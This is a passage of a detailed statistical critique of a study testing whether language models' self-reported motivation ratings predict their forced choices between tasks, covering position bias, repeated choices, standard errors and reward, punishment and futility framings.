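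Leaving out the constant would make the estimated slope too shallow. Suppose a model picks the first task 75% of the time when the ratings are equal, and its true slope is 0.111. When the ratings differ by 10 points, it picks the higher-rated task 90% of the time if that task comes first and 50% if it comes second, which averages to 70%. A model with the same slope and no position bias would pick the higher-rated task 75% of the time. If this happened in the experiment, the real slopes are somewhat steeper than the published ones.

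Nahum and colleagues are also slightly unclear about which number they used in the regression. In their methods, they write that they used a task's "motivational scores" to predict whether a model chose it. This could mean the task's own rating rather than the difference between the two tasks' ratings. But in their results, they describe the effect of reporting more motivation "for one task over the other", which suggests they used the difference.

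### Tasks that appear in several pairs

The standard errors are not right, because they treat each pair as a separate piece of evidence even though many pairs share a task. The 1,500 pairs contain 3,000 places but draw on only 1,305 tasks, so each task appears about 2.3 times. Suppose a model rates the animal shelter task at 90 but tends to avoid it in choices. Pairs with that task will then tend to count against the ratings, although they all reflect the same mismatch.

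Social scientists call a pair of linked things, such as two tasks or two trading countries, a dyad. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) warns that dyads often share a member, so their errors are likely to be correlated, and that many analyses ignore this. It gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for the overlap, with versions for logistic regression and for repeated observations of the same pair. Using the formula corrects the estimate of the slope's uncertainty and leaves the slope itself unchanged.

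We can roughly estimate how much the correction would matter. A typical pair shares a task with about 4.6 other pairs. If the errors of two pairs that share a task have correlation r, the true variance of the slope is about 1 + 4.6r times the reported variance. With r = 0.1, the standard error should be about 21% larger. With r = 0.5, which would be very high, it should be about 82% larger, and Llama's z would drop from 6.26 to 3.4.

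The repeated choices could cause a similar error. Each model chose twice from every pair, and if the regression treated both choices as separate observations, the standard errors could be too small by a further factor of up to 1.4. In the worst case, Llama's z would then be about 2.4, still above 1.96. The other models have larger margins, so overlapping pairs probably don't overturn the basic result for any model. But they make the published p-values, some with more than 40 zeros after the decimal point, much too small to take literally.

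Another remedy is to build the overlap into the model. Researchers can give each task its own adjustment, u, for whatever makes a model pick it more or less often than its rating predicts:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·D + u(A) − u(B)

Statisticians call these adjustments random effects because they are treated as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Two or three appearances are too few to estimate any single task's adjustment well, but together the pairs can show how widely the adjustments vary. If the adjustments are small, the ratings capture most of what makes a task attractive to the language model. If they are large compared to the effect of the ratings, the choices depend mostly on something other than the ratings.

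To measure how well ratings predict new choices, researchers can fit the curve to some of the data and see how often it predicts the rest correctly (its held-out accuracy). None of these statistics shows this directly. Because tasks appear in more than one pair, it would be better to split the tasks than the pairs. With half of the tasks in each group, about 375 pairs would fall entirely within each group, so one set could be used for fitting and the other for testing. A curve with only one or two adjustable numbers is unlikely to overfit, so the main benefit of testing on held-out data would be a percentage that means the same thing for every language model, however it uses the rating scale.

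Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to choose between 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach, comparing all 10,296 pairs ten times each. Autenrieth then fitted a relative of the logistic model that gives each description an average attractiveness and its own amount of randomness. The fitted values matched GPT-5.1's preferred option in 92.79% of comparisons. But they were derived from the same kind of choices they were tested against, with two adjustable numbers per description, so the figure mainly shows that the choices were consistent with each other. Ratings from separate sessions could match far fewer choices and still be better evidence of whether a model's self-reports are informative.

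### Whether ten points mean the same everywhere

The logistic model makes the strong assumption that ratings of 5 and 15 differ as much as ratings of 85 and 95. At the bottom of the scale, both tasks may be things a language model can't do, such as walking a dog and mowing a lawn, and the 10-point difference may be arbitrary. Near the top, where most ratings are, the same difference may separate a task the language model usually picks from one it usually doesn't.

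*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests a related assumption, that a model's valuations of single items should agree with its comparisons between them. The researchers gave six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's preferences. In some sessions, they asked for the most this person would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. In others, they showed the model two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent. If a model estimates that the person would pay up to $200 for one room and $250 for another, and both cost $180, its answer to the second question should be an increase of $50.

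The difference between a model's separate judgments of two options was a poor guide to the size of the difference it gave when it saw both together. Ford and colleagues compared these two differences 48 times for each model, with 15 responses to every question. The mismatch was too large to be chance in 41.7% of comparisons for the most consistent model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and in 87.5% for the least consistent, Llama 3.3 70B.

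The two methods agreed much better on which offer a model favoured than on how strongly it favoured it. They clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons. These counts may miss some reversals, since Ford and colleagues included one only if both results were clearly different from zero. Even so, they suggest that separate ratings can show which of two options a model favours without showing by how much. In the choice test, it would therefore be safer to conclude that a model usually picks the higher-rated task than to conclude that a ten-point difference in ratings triples the odds of it doing so.

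This finding may not apply directly to motivation. The models in that study were judging what someone else would pay, and both measures were numbers, whereas a forced choice only requires the model to pick one task. The results could also be worse for motivation, because a point of motivation, unlike a dollar, has no fixed meaning outside the prompt.

A model's ratings can depend on the numbers on the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had models grade responses on different scales and converted the results to a common range. On a test of how well responses followed instructions, switching from a five-point scale to a 0–100 scale moved 24% of scores by more than 10 points and 13% by more than 20. On five other tests, between 5% and 9% of scores moved by more than 10 points. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* found that models rating toxicity on a scale centred on zero tended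 to use zero for "not toxic", even though the scale went lower. A model asked to rate its motivation from −50 to 50 might similarly use zero for "not motivated", which would change the spacing between its ratings.

Researchers can check whether the spacing between ratings matters without collecting new data. They could take all pairs of tasks rated about 10 points apart, group them by where they fall on the scale, and see how often the model picked the higher-rated task in each group. If it did so 75% of the time near the top but only half the time near the bottom, a single slope would be misleading for both. They could also replace the ratings with ranks, which keep the order but discard the distances. If the ranks predicted the choices just as well, the distances would add little, and researchers could limit their claim to the order of the ratings.

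## What consistent and alternating choices show

Each model chose twice from every pair of tasks. A choice is consistent if the model picked the same task both times, and alternating if it picked each task once. When a model chose consistently, it had rated the task it picked about 12 points higher than the other, on average. Nahum and colleagues found this difference significant for all five models, but found no significant difference in ratings for any model when it alternated.

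This comparison assumes that a real preference should repeat. A model that would much rather plan a vacation than count to a billion should choose the vacation again when it gets the same pair in a new session. If it has little preference between two tasks, its choice will often switch by chance. If the ratings reflect the same preferences, the two tasks' ratings should be far apart in consistent pairs and close together in alternating ones. The published result fits this. But two choices are a weak test of stability, and the finding about alternating pairs could easily have been the same even if the ratings in those pairs were far apart.

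### How much two choices reveal

Suppose a model picks task A with probability p every time it sees a certain pair. Because the sessions are independent, it picks A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)², so

P(same task twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

An indifferent model (p = 0.5) will pick the same task twice half the time. The table shows how slowly this rate rises as the preference gets stronger, and what would happen with five choices instead of two.

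| Chance of picking A | Same task in 2 out of 2 choices | Same task in 5 out of 5 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 52% | 9% |
| 70% | 58% | 17% |
| 80% | 68% | 33% |
| 90% | 82% | 59% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% |

A model may therefore have no preference in many of the pairs where it chooses consistently. Suppose a model is indifferent in half of its pairs and picks its favourite 90% of the time in the rest. It will choose consistently in 66% of pairs, and it will be indifferent in 38% of those. Alternating choices are more informative in this example, since the model is indifferent in 74% of the pairs where it alternates.

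Asking five times would identify most of the pairs where the model is indifferent, but a model with a 90% preference would choose the other task at least once in 41% of pairs. With more repetitions, recording how often the model picked each task is better than sorting the pairs into two groups. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities may not need to repeat the question, because the probabilities of "1" and "2" at the point where the model writes the task number would give p directly.

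Consistency also depends on the sampling temperature. A model that picks A 55% of the time at T = 1 will pick it about 88% of the time at T = 0.1, where its two choices will match 79% of the time. High consistency at a low temperature is therefore poor evidence of a strong preference.

Two matching choices show the direction of a preference more clearly than one. If the odds of picking A over B are 3 to 1, the odds of picking A twice rather than B twice are 9 to 1. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o picks a task it rated 10 points higher 75% of the time, so it should pick that task in about 90% of the consistent pairs. A curve fitted only to consistent pairs could therefore be twice as steep as one fitted to every choice. Nahum and colleagues don't say which choices they used in the regression. If they used only the consistent ones, GPT-4o's chance of picking the higher-rated task in a single choice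 could be as low as 64%.

They also don't report how many pairs of each kind there were, but the average motivation gap offers some evidence. An alternating pair adds nothing to the gap, because its rating difference is added once and subtracted once. If the gap test had included every choice, the average gap would be roughly the gap in consistent pairs multiplied by their share of all pairs. But the table's average gap is almost identical to the 12 points for consistent pairs, so either the test left out the alternating pairs, or the models alternated in no more than about 5% of pairs.

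The repeated choices could also help explain why Llama's curve is so shallow. Llama picks a task it rated 10 points higher only 55% of the time. It might be close to indifferent in all such pairs, in which case it would alternate in about half of them. Or it might have firm preferences that its ratings fail to capture, so that it always picks the higher-rated task in 55% of the pairs and the lower-rated one in the other 45%, and never alternates. Both cases would produce the same slope.

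Researchers could test which is closer to the truth by comparing each model's actual rate of alternation with the rate its curve predicts. They would first need to rule out the order of the tasks in the prompt as another source of stability.

### Picking a position instead of a task

The tasks in a pair came in the same order both times, so a model that always picked Task 1, whatever it was, would apparently count as perfectly consistent.

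However, position bias could not have produced the 12-point gap. The order within each pair was random, so the first task was no more likely than the second to have the higher rating. Choices that depend only on position therefore have an average gap of about zero, and including them shrinks the overall gap. If position alone accounted for 40% of the consistent pairs, the remaining pairs would need a 20-point gap for the average to be 12. Since the researchers drew the order only once, the first tasks may have had slightly higher ratings by chance. With 1,500 pairs, this could shift the gap by about 3 points for Llama and less for the other models.

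One column in the published table shows how often the models, without any framing, picked the task in each pair that the researchers had randomly designated to receive a promised reward or other framing in later runs. These rates ranged from 48.1% to 51.1%, but they can't reveal position bias. The designated task's position was random, so a model that always picked Task 1 would also have scored about 50%. Anyone with the published data could check for position bias by counting how often each model picked Task 1. For an unbiased model, this should fall within about 2.6 percentage points of 50%.

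Position bias can be very large in this kind of choice. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, asked two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, to choose between ways of running a hospital emergency department. One option had shorter waiting times, and the other kept a minor injuries unit open for fewer hours, which takes fewer resources. The models answered from the perspective of a patient, a physician or an operations manager. When they saw a pair twice in the same order, they repeated their choice 75% to 90% of the time. When they saw a pair in both orders, they picked the same option only 19% to 61% of the time.

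The smaller model's results are close to what we would expect if it had ignored the options. It picked the first option in 87% of comparisons as a patient, 90% as a physician and 86% as an operations manager. A model that picked the first option that often, regardless of what the options were, would pick the same option in both orders 22%, 18% and 25% of the time. The smaller model did so 26%, 19% and 23% of the time. If researchers had repeated each question in a fixed order, as Nahum and colleagues did, a model that ignored the options would have looked consistent in 75% to 82% of pairs.

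The larger model also favoured the first option, but the content of the options affected its choices more, at least in some roles. As an operations manager, it picked the first option 69% of the time. If content had no effect, it would have picked the same option in both orders 42% of the time, but it did so 61% of the time. Boresta and colleagues also tested whether waiting times and opening hours predicted choices in new pairs better than order alone. They found clear evidence of this for the larger model as a patient and as an operations manager, but not for the other four combinations of model and role.

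A position bias that shifts the log odds by a fixed amount has the most influence when the model has little reason to prefer either option. Suppose the bias makes a model pick the first of two equally attractive tasks 75% of the time. If the model would pick its favourite 95% of the time without the bias, the same bias raises this to 98% when the favourite comes first and lowers it to 86% when it comes second. The models in the hospital experiment behaved broadly like this. When one option was better on both waiting times and opening hours, the larger model picked it all 30 times, regardless of order. Among the consistent pairs in Nahum and colleagues' data, position is therefore most likely to have decided the choice when the two tasks had similar ratings.

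Swapping the task order for the second choice would separate the two explanations without adding any choices. A model that prefers the itinerary would pick Task 1 when the itinerary comes first and Task 2 when it comes second, while a model with a strong bias toward the first option would pick Task 1 both times.

As Boresta and colleagues point out, a model might change its choice after a swap by chance rather than because of the order. But a model without position bias should pick Task 1 both times about as often as it picks Task 2 both times. In the logistic model, where the constant a measures position bias, picking Task 1 both times is exp(2a) times as common as picking Task 2 both times, however strongly the model prefers one of the tasks. If a model picks the first of two equally rated tasks 75% of the time, that ratio is 9 to 1. Researchers can therefore estimate the bias just by counting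 these two outcomes.

### Why the result for alternating pairs says little

When a difference is non-significant, the data can't distinguish it from zero, which is much weaker than showing that it is zero. How much weaker depends on the number of pairs, and Nahum and colleagues report neither that number nor any other statistic for the alternating pairs. Suppose a model alternated in 5% of its pairs, or 75 of them, and its rating differences had a standard deviation of 25 points. A difference would need to be almost 6 points to reach significance, so a real difference of 5 points would be non-significant more than half the time.

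A more serious problem is how to calculate the rating difference for an alternating pair. In a consistent pair, researchers can subtract the unchosen task's rating from the chosen task's. In an alternating pair, the model chose each task once, so the difference has no natural sign. Nahum and colleagues don't explain how they handled this. If they included both choices, the two differences average to zero whatever the ratings are.

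Because the tasks are in random order, subtracting Task 2's rating from Task 1's would still give an average near zero. For example, if one alternating pair has ratings of 90 and 15 and another has ratings of 20 and 85, the differences are 75 and −65, which average to 5, even though the ratings within each pair are about 70 points apart.

There is an exception if the model has a position bias. A model that favours Task 1 will alternate most often when it finds Task 2 somewhat more attractive, because its preference then offsets its bias. With GPT-4o's slope, and a bias that makes it pick the first of two equally rated tasks 75% of the time, the two would cancel out when Task 2 is rated 10 points higher. The average difference in alternating pairs, Task 1's rating minus Task 2's, would then be negative and, with enough pairs, significant. If the researchers subtracted in this order, their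 null result is some evidence against a strong position bias in the models with steep slopes, but it isn't evidence that the ratings were close.

Absolute differences would avoid the problem because they measure how far apart two ratings are, regardless of which is higher. If alternation reflects near-indifference, the average absolute difference should be smaller in alternating pairs than in consistent ones. The difference in alternating pairs won't be zero, because noise alone would separate the ratings of equally attractive tasks, by about 11 points on average in Llama's case.

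The two groups also need a direct comparison. Suppose ratings were 20 points apart in consistent pairs, with a standard error of 1, and 15 points apart in alternating pairs, with a standard error of 4. The 5-point difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be chance. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other doesn't establish that the effect differs between them, so statisticians use an interaction test to check. Here the test has to use the absolute difference in ratings, because the signed difference can average out to zero in alternating pairs for the reasons above.

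Another option is to use the absolute difference between a model's ratings to predict whether it alternates. If GPT-4o has no position bias and its choices depend only on its ratings, its fitted curve implies that it should alternate in 50% of pairs with equal ratings, 37% of pairs rated 10 points apart, 18% at 20 points and 7% at 30 points. These predictions could turn out to be wrong. For Llama, the predicted rate falls only from 50% to 46% over the same range, so its alternating choices would be hard to learn from even with a better test.

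To claim that the ratings in alternating pairs are practically equal, researchers would need an equivalence test. They would decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 5 points, which is about how much the models' two ratings of the same task differed on average. They would then check whether the confidence interval for the average absolute difference ends below 5, which would rule out a larger difference. Llama would almost certainly fail, and reasonably so, because its ratings are too noisy to show that two tasks are equally attractive.

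### Other reasons to switch

A model might also switch between tasks when it isn't close to indifferent. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of randomness in a model's choices. One kind fades as one option becomes clearly better, like the randomness in the logistic model. The other is a lapse, in which the model picks at random regardless of how attractive the options are. If ε is the probability of a lapse, their approach gives the following formula for a choice between two tasks:

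P(choose A) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−(a + b·D))) + ε/2

With a lapse rate of 10%, a model with an overwhelming preference still chooses the preferred task only 95% of the time, so it will alternate in about 9.5% of such pairs. Without lapses, the alternation rate would fall towards zero as the ratings moved apart. Lapses are therefore easiest to spot in lopsided pairs, like counting to a billion and planning a vacation. If a model alternates there, the ratings may be right and the choice may have been a slip. Lapses also flatten the slope of a logistic curve that doesn't account for them, because a few choices of much lower-rated tasks have a large effect on the fit.

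Two choices per pair reveal little about lapses in any one pair. Abels and colleagues had each model play three games about sharing money and resources, with 100 scenarios per game played ten times each, partly to estimate the two kinds of randomness separately.

The hospital experiment gives a rough idea of how common lapses might be. The larger Qwen model made no mistakes in 30 choices where one option was better in both respects. This is compatible with a lapse rate anywhere from zero to about 20%, since a random lapse still picks the better option half the time. The smaller model made six mistakes in 30 choices, all when the better option came second. Six random lapses would all occur with the better option in the same position only about 3% of the time, so position bias is a better explanation.

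People switch too, and economists have studied why. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between pairs of lotteries over 40 rounds. Ten questions recurred, spaced apart and without warning, and 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one of them across three identical repetitions. Later, the researchers told the students they would ask seven of the questions three times in a row, and 71% still gave different answers. The students were paid for only one randomly selected round, so they had no reason to spread their bets across rounds.

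Almost all the switching occurred in four questions that the researchers had designed to be hard. One offered a choice between a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and another paying 16, 16, 94 or 94. Between 39% and 51% of the students switched on each of these questions when the repetitions were far apart. Students rarely switched on the other questions, even when little was at stake. In one of these, the first lottery always paid 17 tokens and the second paid 17 or 18 with equal chances. The difference was worth only half a token on average, but at most 6% of the students switched, because the second lottery could never pay less.

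People switched when each option had a different attraction, such as a safer minimum or a better chance of a large payout. If they had switched only because two options were worth nearly the same to them, they would have switched most often between 17 tokens and 17 or 18, and they didn't. If models are similar, they could alternate between two very different tasks even when their ratings are well apart, and choose consistently between two similar tasks whose ratings differ by a single point.

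Of the students who gave different answers in the announced repetitions, 79% said they did so deliberately, often to hedge. In some rounds, the students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a later overview by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), concludes that a desire to randomise is one cause of switching, alongside changing preferences and mistakes. It also describes an experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker in which people made the same choice only twice, and 28% switched. By the formula above, some of those who didn't switch probably had no firm preference and happened to pick the same option again.

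Two of these explanations for people's choices don't fit the models in Nahum and colleagues' experiment well. A person's preferences can change with mood or new information, but a model starts each session with the same weights and prompt. It also can't hedge across two choices, because the second session has no record of the first. A model could in principle decide within a single session to choose at random, and a newer model that reasons first might write that decision down, but these models had to write 1 or 2 before anything else.

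That leaves indifference, the two kinds of randomness, and incomparability. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good, which might be true of writing a poem and debugging a program. Agranov and Ortoleva note that people may randomise because they can't compare two options. Repeating the choice doesn't distinguish incomparability from indifference, since a model could pick each task half the time in either case.

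Suppose a model picks a poem task and a debugging task equally often. A small improvement to one of them could show whether the model finds the two equally attractive. The researcher removes a tedious requirement from the poem task and confirms that the model reliably picks the new version over the old one. If the model was indifferent between the original tasks, it should now pick the improved poem task over the debugging clearly more than half the time. If it still picks each equally often, the original tasks were not equally attractive, and a single rating for each can't express how they compare.

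## Changing the incentive on one task

The two tasks in a pair differ in many ways. A model may rate a vacation itinerary above counting to a billion, and also choose it, because the itinerary is shorter, sounds more pleasant, or can be finished. To test whether the rating and the choice share a source, researchers can keep the tasks the same and change the incentive on one of them. If they do share a source, an incentive that changes it should move both measures in the same direction.

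If the woman's diary and step counter both track how active she is, a sprained ankle should lower both. If her step count falls sharply while she writes about her most active week yet, at least one of them is tracking something else. Failing this kind of test is more informative than passing it, because an incentive could move both measures for unrelated reasons.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, argue that independent measures that agree across many conditions are probably measuring the same thing. They first asked models made by Anthropic what they would most like to talk about. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each holding a different kind of letter: its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model. The researchers later added costs and rewards to see whether the model's decisions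 changed. They took this method from research on how animals trade one need against another. Stated preferences generally correlated with behaviour, but more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. The models could see their own earlier actions, so their choices were not independent.

Nahum and colleagues changed the incentives in independent sessions, for ratings as well as choices. The results are much less consistent than their averages suggest.

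### The three framings

A framing is a sentence added to a task to raise or lower motivation. In each of the 1,500 pairs, Nahum and colleagues added the framing to only one task, chosen at random. If the framing has no effect, models should choose the framed task about 50% of the time.

The money framing offered the model a reward: "Successfully completing TASK 1 [or TASK 2] will earn you a $1000 reward." The punishment framing threatened a penalty. The futility framing presented the task as futile, drawing on research on learned helplessness, in which people and animals stop trying after they learn that their efforts make no difference.

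The framing appeared in different places in the rating and choice prompts. It came before the question about motivation in the rating prompt, but after "Choose one task and do it" in the choice prompt, so there it was one of the last things the model read before writing 1 or 2.

The researchers also collected ratings under seven other framings: competition, legacy, purpose, encouragement, guilt, a threatened loss of money, and a statement that the task was meaningless. They left these out of the choice test because they could not apply such framings to only one task of a pair. For example, they could not encourage a model for the first task and keep the second neutral. This reason is less convincing for the threatened loss and the statement that the task was meaningless, which seem as easy to attach to a single task as a reward or futility. Those two framings also had the largest effects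 on ratings. Across all models, the average rating was 75 without a framing, 91 with the threatened loss and 56 when the task was described as meaningless.

### Framed ratings and framed choices

The table shows how much each framing changed a model's average rating and how often the model chose the framed task. Without a framing, the models chose the designated task 50% of the time on average.

| Model | Money: rating change | Money: share choosing it | Punishment: rating change | Punishment: share choosing it | Futility: rating change | Futility: share choosing it |
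|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +10.9 | 70.7% | +14.6† | 43.2% | +4.2 | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | +7.8† | 83.7% | +0.6† | 75.6% | −3.0† | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.5 | 88.0% | +17.7 | 78.6% | −28.7 | 0.7% |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | +4.0 | 95.1% | +5.5 | 50.4% | −0.4 | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +11.0 | 67.9% | +21.5† | 62.5% | −9.0 | 2.4% |
| Average | +7.0 | 81.1% | +12.0 | 62.1% | −7.4 | 12.5% |

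The five rating changes marked † may be wrong. For each of these cells, Nahum and colleagues published the same average rating before and after the task, to three decimal places. Two averages over 1,305 tasks would almost never match that closely by chance, so one set of ratings probably replaced the other by mistake. The t-statistics have the signs that the repeated averages imply, which suggests that the mistake was in the data and not in typing up the table. All of GPT-4o Mini's framed ratings have this problem, so its row gives little evidence about how ratings relate to choices. The choice shares come from separate sessions and are not affected.

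All five models chose the rewarded task more than half the time and the futile task less than a quarter of the time. They differed on the punished task, which Llama chose in 78.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 43.2%. Mistral chose it in 50.4%, which is what we would expect if it had ignored the threat.

### What the averages hide

On average, ratings seem to track choices across the framings. The reward raised both, and futility lowered both. But punishment raised ratings more than the reward did, by 12 points compared to 7, and affected choices much less.

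The individual models fit less well. In seven of the ten cells without repeated ratings, the rating and the choice moved in the same direction. In two others, both for Mistral, either the rating or the choice clearly moved, but not both. Punishment raised Mistral's ratings without changing its choices, and futility made it avoid tasks that it rated almost the same as before.

In the tenth cell, the rating and the choice share moved in opposite directions. Futility raised GPT-4o's average rating from 81.6 to 85.8, but GPT-4o chose the futile task only 24.7% of the time. Someone relying on the ratings would have predicted that it would choose futile tasks slightly more often than others. Punishment seems to show the same conflict, with a rating of 96.1 and a share of 43.2%, but that rating is one of the repeated ones. If it was actually given after the task, the conflict could disappear.

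The size of a model's rating change is also not consistently related to how often it chose the task. For futility, the more a model lowered its ratings, the less often it chose the futile task, without exception. For money, the order is almost exactly the reverse of what the ratings would predict. Gemini and GPT-4o raised their ratings the most and chose the rewarded task least often, while Llama and Mistral raised theirs the least and chose it most often. This may be partly because models with firm preferences between tasks are harder to sway with a reward. Five models are also too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

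The averages of the other statistics also hide differences between models. The average motivation gap was 11.9 points without a framing, 11.9 with money, 12.0 with punishment and 13.7 with futility, which would suggest that ratings predicted choices about equally well in every condition. But GPT-4o's gap fell from 14.0 to 8.3 with futility, and its slope fell from 0.111 to 0.033 with futility and to 0.018 with punishment. Llama's gap rose from 10.2 to 29.7 with futility, which kept the average up.

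Llama almost never chose the futile task, so the 28.7-point difference between its average unframed rating (67.6) and its average futile rating (38.9) accounts for nearly all of its gap. A single strong framing can produce a large gap like this even if the ratings don't otherwise predict the model's choices. Llama's large gap therefore doesn't mean that its ratings had become better at distinguishing between tasks.

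Nahum and colleagues report the effects of framings on effort and performance separately for each model, because combining them "masks meaningful differences". The same caution about averaging should apply to choices. They randomly assigned the framings, so their experiment shows that framings change both choices and ratings. But a framing can change both without the change in rating predicting the change in choice.

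### How much the ratings could explain

The unframed slopes can be used to check the size of the effects. Suppose a model rates two tasks equally, and a framing then changes one of the ratings. If the framing affects the choice only as much as the rating change implies, the logistic formula, with a = 0 and D equal to that change, gives the probability that the model will choose the framed task. This is roughly the furthest from 50% that we should expect the average share to move, because the same rating change has less effect in the many pairs where the model already has a clear favourite.

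For GPT-4o, a rise of 10.9 points with a slope of 0.111 gives 77%, and the actual share for the rewarded task was 70.7%. For Gemini, the formula gives 61%, and the actual share was 67.9%. The ratings account for the effect of money fairly well in these two cases, which are the best evidence in the framing experiment that ratings and choices can both respond to an incentive.

The formula fails for the other two models with usable ratings. It predicts that Llama would choose the rewarded task 51% of the time and Mistral 53%, but they chose it 88.0% and 95.1% of the time. On Llama's unframed curve, a share of 88% corresponds to a rating difference of about 100 points, the entire scale, whereas its ratings rose by 1.5. Noise in the ratings or a missing constant might make the published slope too shallow, but Llama's would have to be more than 60 times steeper to predict 88%.

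Futility also affected choices far more than the ratings suggest. The formula gives 36% for Llama and 41% for Gemini, but the actual shares were 0.7% and 2.4%. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 61%, but the actual share was below 50%.

Average rating changes are a crude basis for this comparison, since a framing may raise the ratings of some tasks and lower others. Researchers with the published data could instead add the framing to the logistic model:

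ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·D + c·F

Here D includes the framing's effect on the ratings, and F is 1 if the first task has the framing and −1 if the second does. If the ratings reflect the framing's full effect on the choice, c should be close to zero. A large c would mean that the framing also affects the choice in a way the ratings don't reflect. For Llama and Mistral, c would almost certainly be large for the money framing.

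### One task alone or two side by side

One possible reason for the mismatches is that a rating judges a single task, whereas a choice compares two. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that this difference can have a large effect. They asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When the models rated one amount at a time, they often gave even small gains high ratings. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated gains of up to £2 at an average of 76% of the maximum and gains of £6 to £12 at the maximum, which left little room to distinguish small gains from large ones.

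When the researchers had two models rate all the amounts together in one prompt, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. In a separate experiment, models chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less, so they could clearly tell the amounts apart when choosing. When they rated each amount separately, these models gave higher ratings to gains than to equal losses, but this difference largely disappeared from their choices. In the two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely, the ratings did not reliably explain the choices better than the amounts of money did.

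Something similar could explain GPT-4o's response to futility. If a user tells a model that its only task is futile and asks how motivated it is, a model trained to be helpful may say it is still motivated. When another task is available, it can avoid the futile one without appearing unhelpful. Punishment may work this way too. Threats in prompts often concern failure, as in "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!", a prompt from a technical report by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. A model with only one task can only try hard, but a model with two can escape the threat by picking the other task.

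A forced choice can also make a slight preference look decisive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o Mini judged pairs of responses. The scores it gave the two sides separately differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, which was not significant. It still picked winners when it had to, but many of those verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question. Llama chose the rewarded task 88% of the time, whereas unstable verdicts would have favoured it about half the time. A forced choice could have produced this result only if the reward gave Llama a small but consistent reason to choose the task.

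Researchers could test this explanation by showing a model both tasks in the same prompt, with the framing applied to only one, and asking it to rate both. If GPT-4o then rated the futile task lower, the conflict between its ratings and choices would come from rating the tasks separately. If it still rated the futile task higher but avoided it in choices, seeing the tasks together would not explain the conflict.

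### Room at the top of the scale

Another possibility is that some ratings had little room to rise. GPT-4o's average rating was 81.6 out of 100 without a framing, so even the most effective incentive could add only 18.4 points. A task rated 95 can gain at most 5 points, even if the model chooses it much more often.

This can't explain why the promise of money raised Llama's average rating by only 1.5 points, from 67.6. The threatened loss of money raised it to 96.0 and competition raised it to 90.5, so it had plenty of room to rise. Mistral's average also had room to rise further. The promised reward raised it from 81.0 to 85.0, but guilt raised it to 89.8.

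The limit also doesn't explain GPT-4o's result for futility, since the rating needed to fall. GPT-4o was capable of lowering its ratings, because its average dropped to 67.0 when the researchers described tasks as meaningless.

### Ratings that leave out the reward

Llama may have kept its ratings almost the same because it took the question to be about the task itself. A person who hates ironing might do it for $1,000 and still say she has no enthusiasm for it. Deci's distinction between intrinsic motivation and external rewards would make both responses reasonable. The wording of the rating prompt is only "How motivated are you", so a model could include the reward or leave it out.

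A commenter on *Do LLMs have desires*, an online post about experiments that tied rewards to the quality of a model's writing, suggests that when a model rates how much it would like to do a task, as in the ratings Nahum and colleagues collected, it may instead be predicting how well it will do. A reward makes a task more worth choosing but no easier, so the rating should stay about the same while the model's choice changes.

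Both ideas fit Llama's response to the monetary reward. They fit GPT-4o and Gemini less well, because the reward raised their ratings by about 11 points. But Llama's ratings rose by 28 points when it stood to lose money, so if it was leaving out external rewards, it did so only when the money was a gain.

### A framing as a hint

The models may also have taken the framing as a hint about which task to pick. A user who offers $1,000 for Task 1 presumably wants Task 1 done, and a user who calls Task 2 futile presumably doesn't want anyone to waste time on it. A model trained to follow instructions could act on this without being any more motivated. A rating prompt contains only one task, so the framing can't hint at which to choose. The same reply thread includes a warning that models "absolutely pick up on" cues about what researchers want them to do.

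This explanation fits the choice data better than the others. Money and futility are clear hints, and all five models' choices moved in the expected direction, often by far more than their ratings did. A threat of punishment is ambiguous, because it could mean that the task is important or that it is best avoided, and the models' choices differed in response to it.

A simpler explanation is that naming a task number just before the model has to write one makes the model more likely to write that number. This could add to the effect of money, but it doesn't explain the results on its own, since Mistral chose the rewarded task 95.1% of the time and the punished task only about half the time, and every model avoided the futile task.

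Varying the reward would help distinguish the effect of a hint from that of an incentive. If $1 draws almost as many choices as $1,000, the models are probably responding to the user singling out a task. Researchers could also promise $900 for one task and $1,000 for the other, so that only the amount singles one out. If the choices and the separate ratings both followed the amounts, a hint would be a much less likely explanation for their agreement.

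## Other explanations for the agreement

Even if a model's ratings predict its choices, it takes an argument to get from there to motivation:

1. In a separate session, the model tends to choose the task it rated higher.
2. It can't have copied the rating, and the tendency is too strong to be chance.
3. Something must therefore influence both the rating and the choice.
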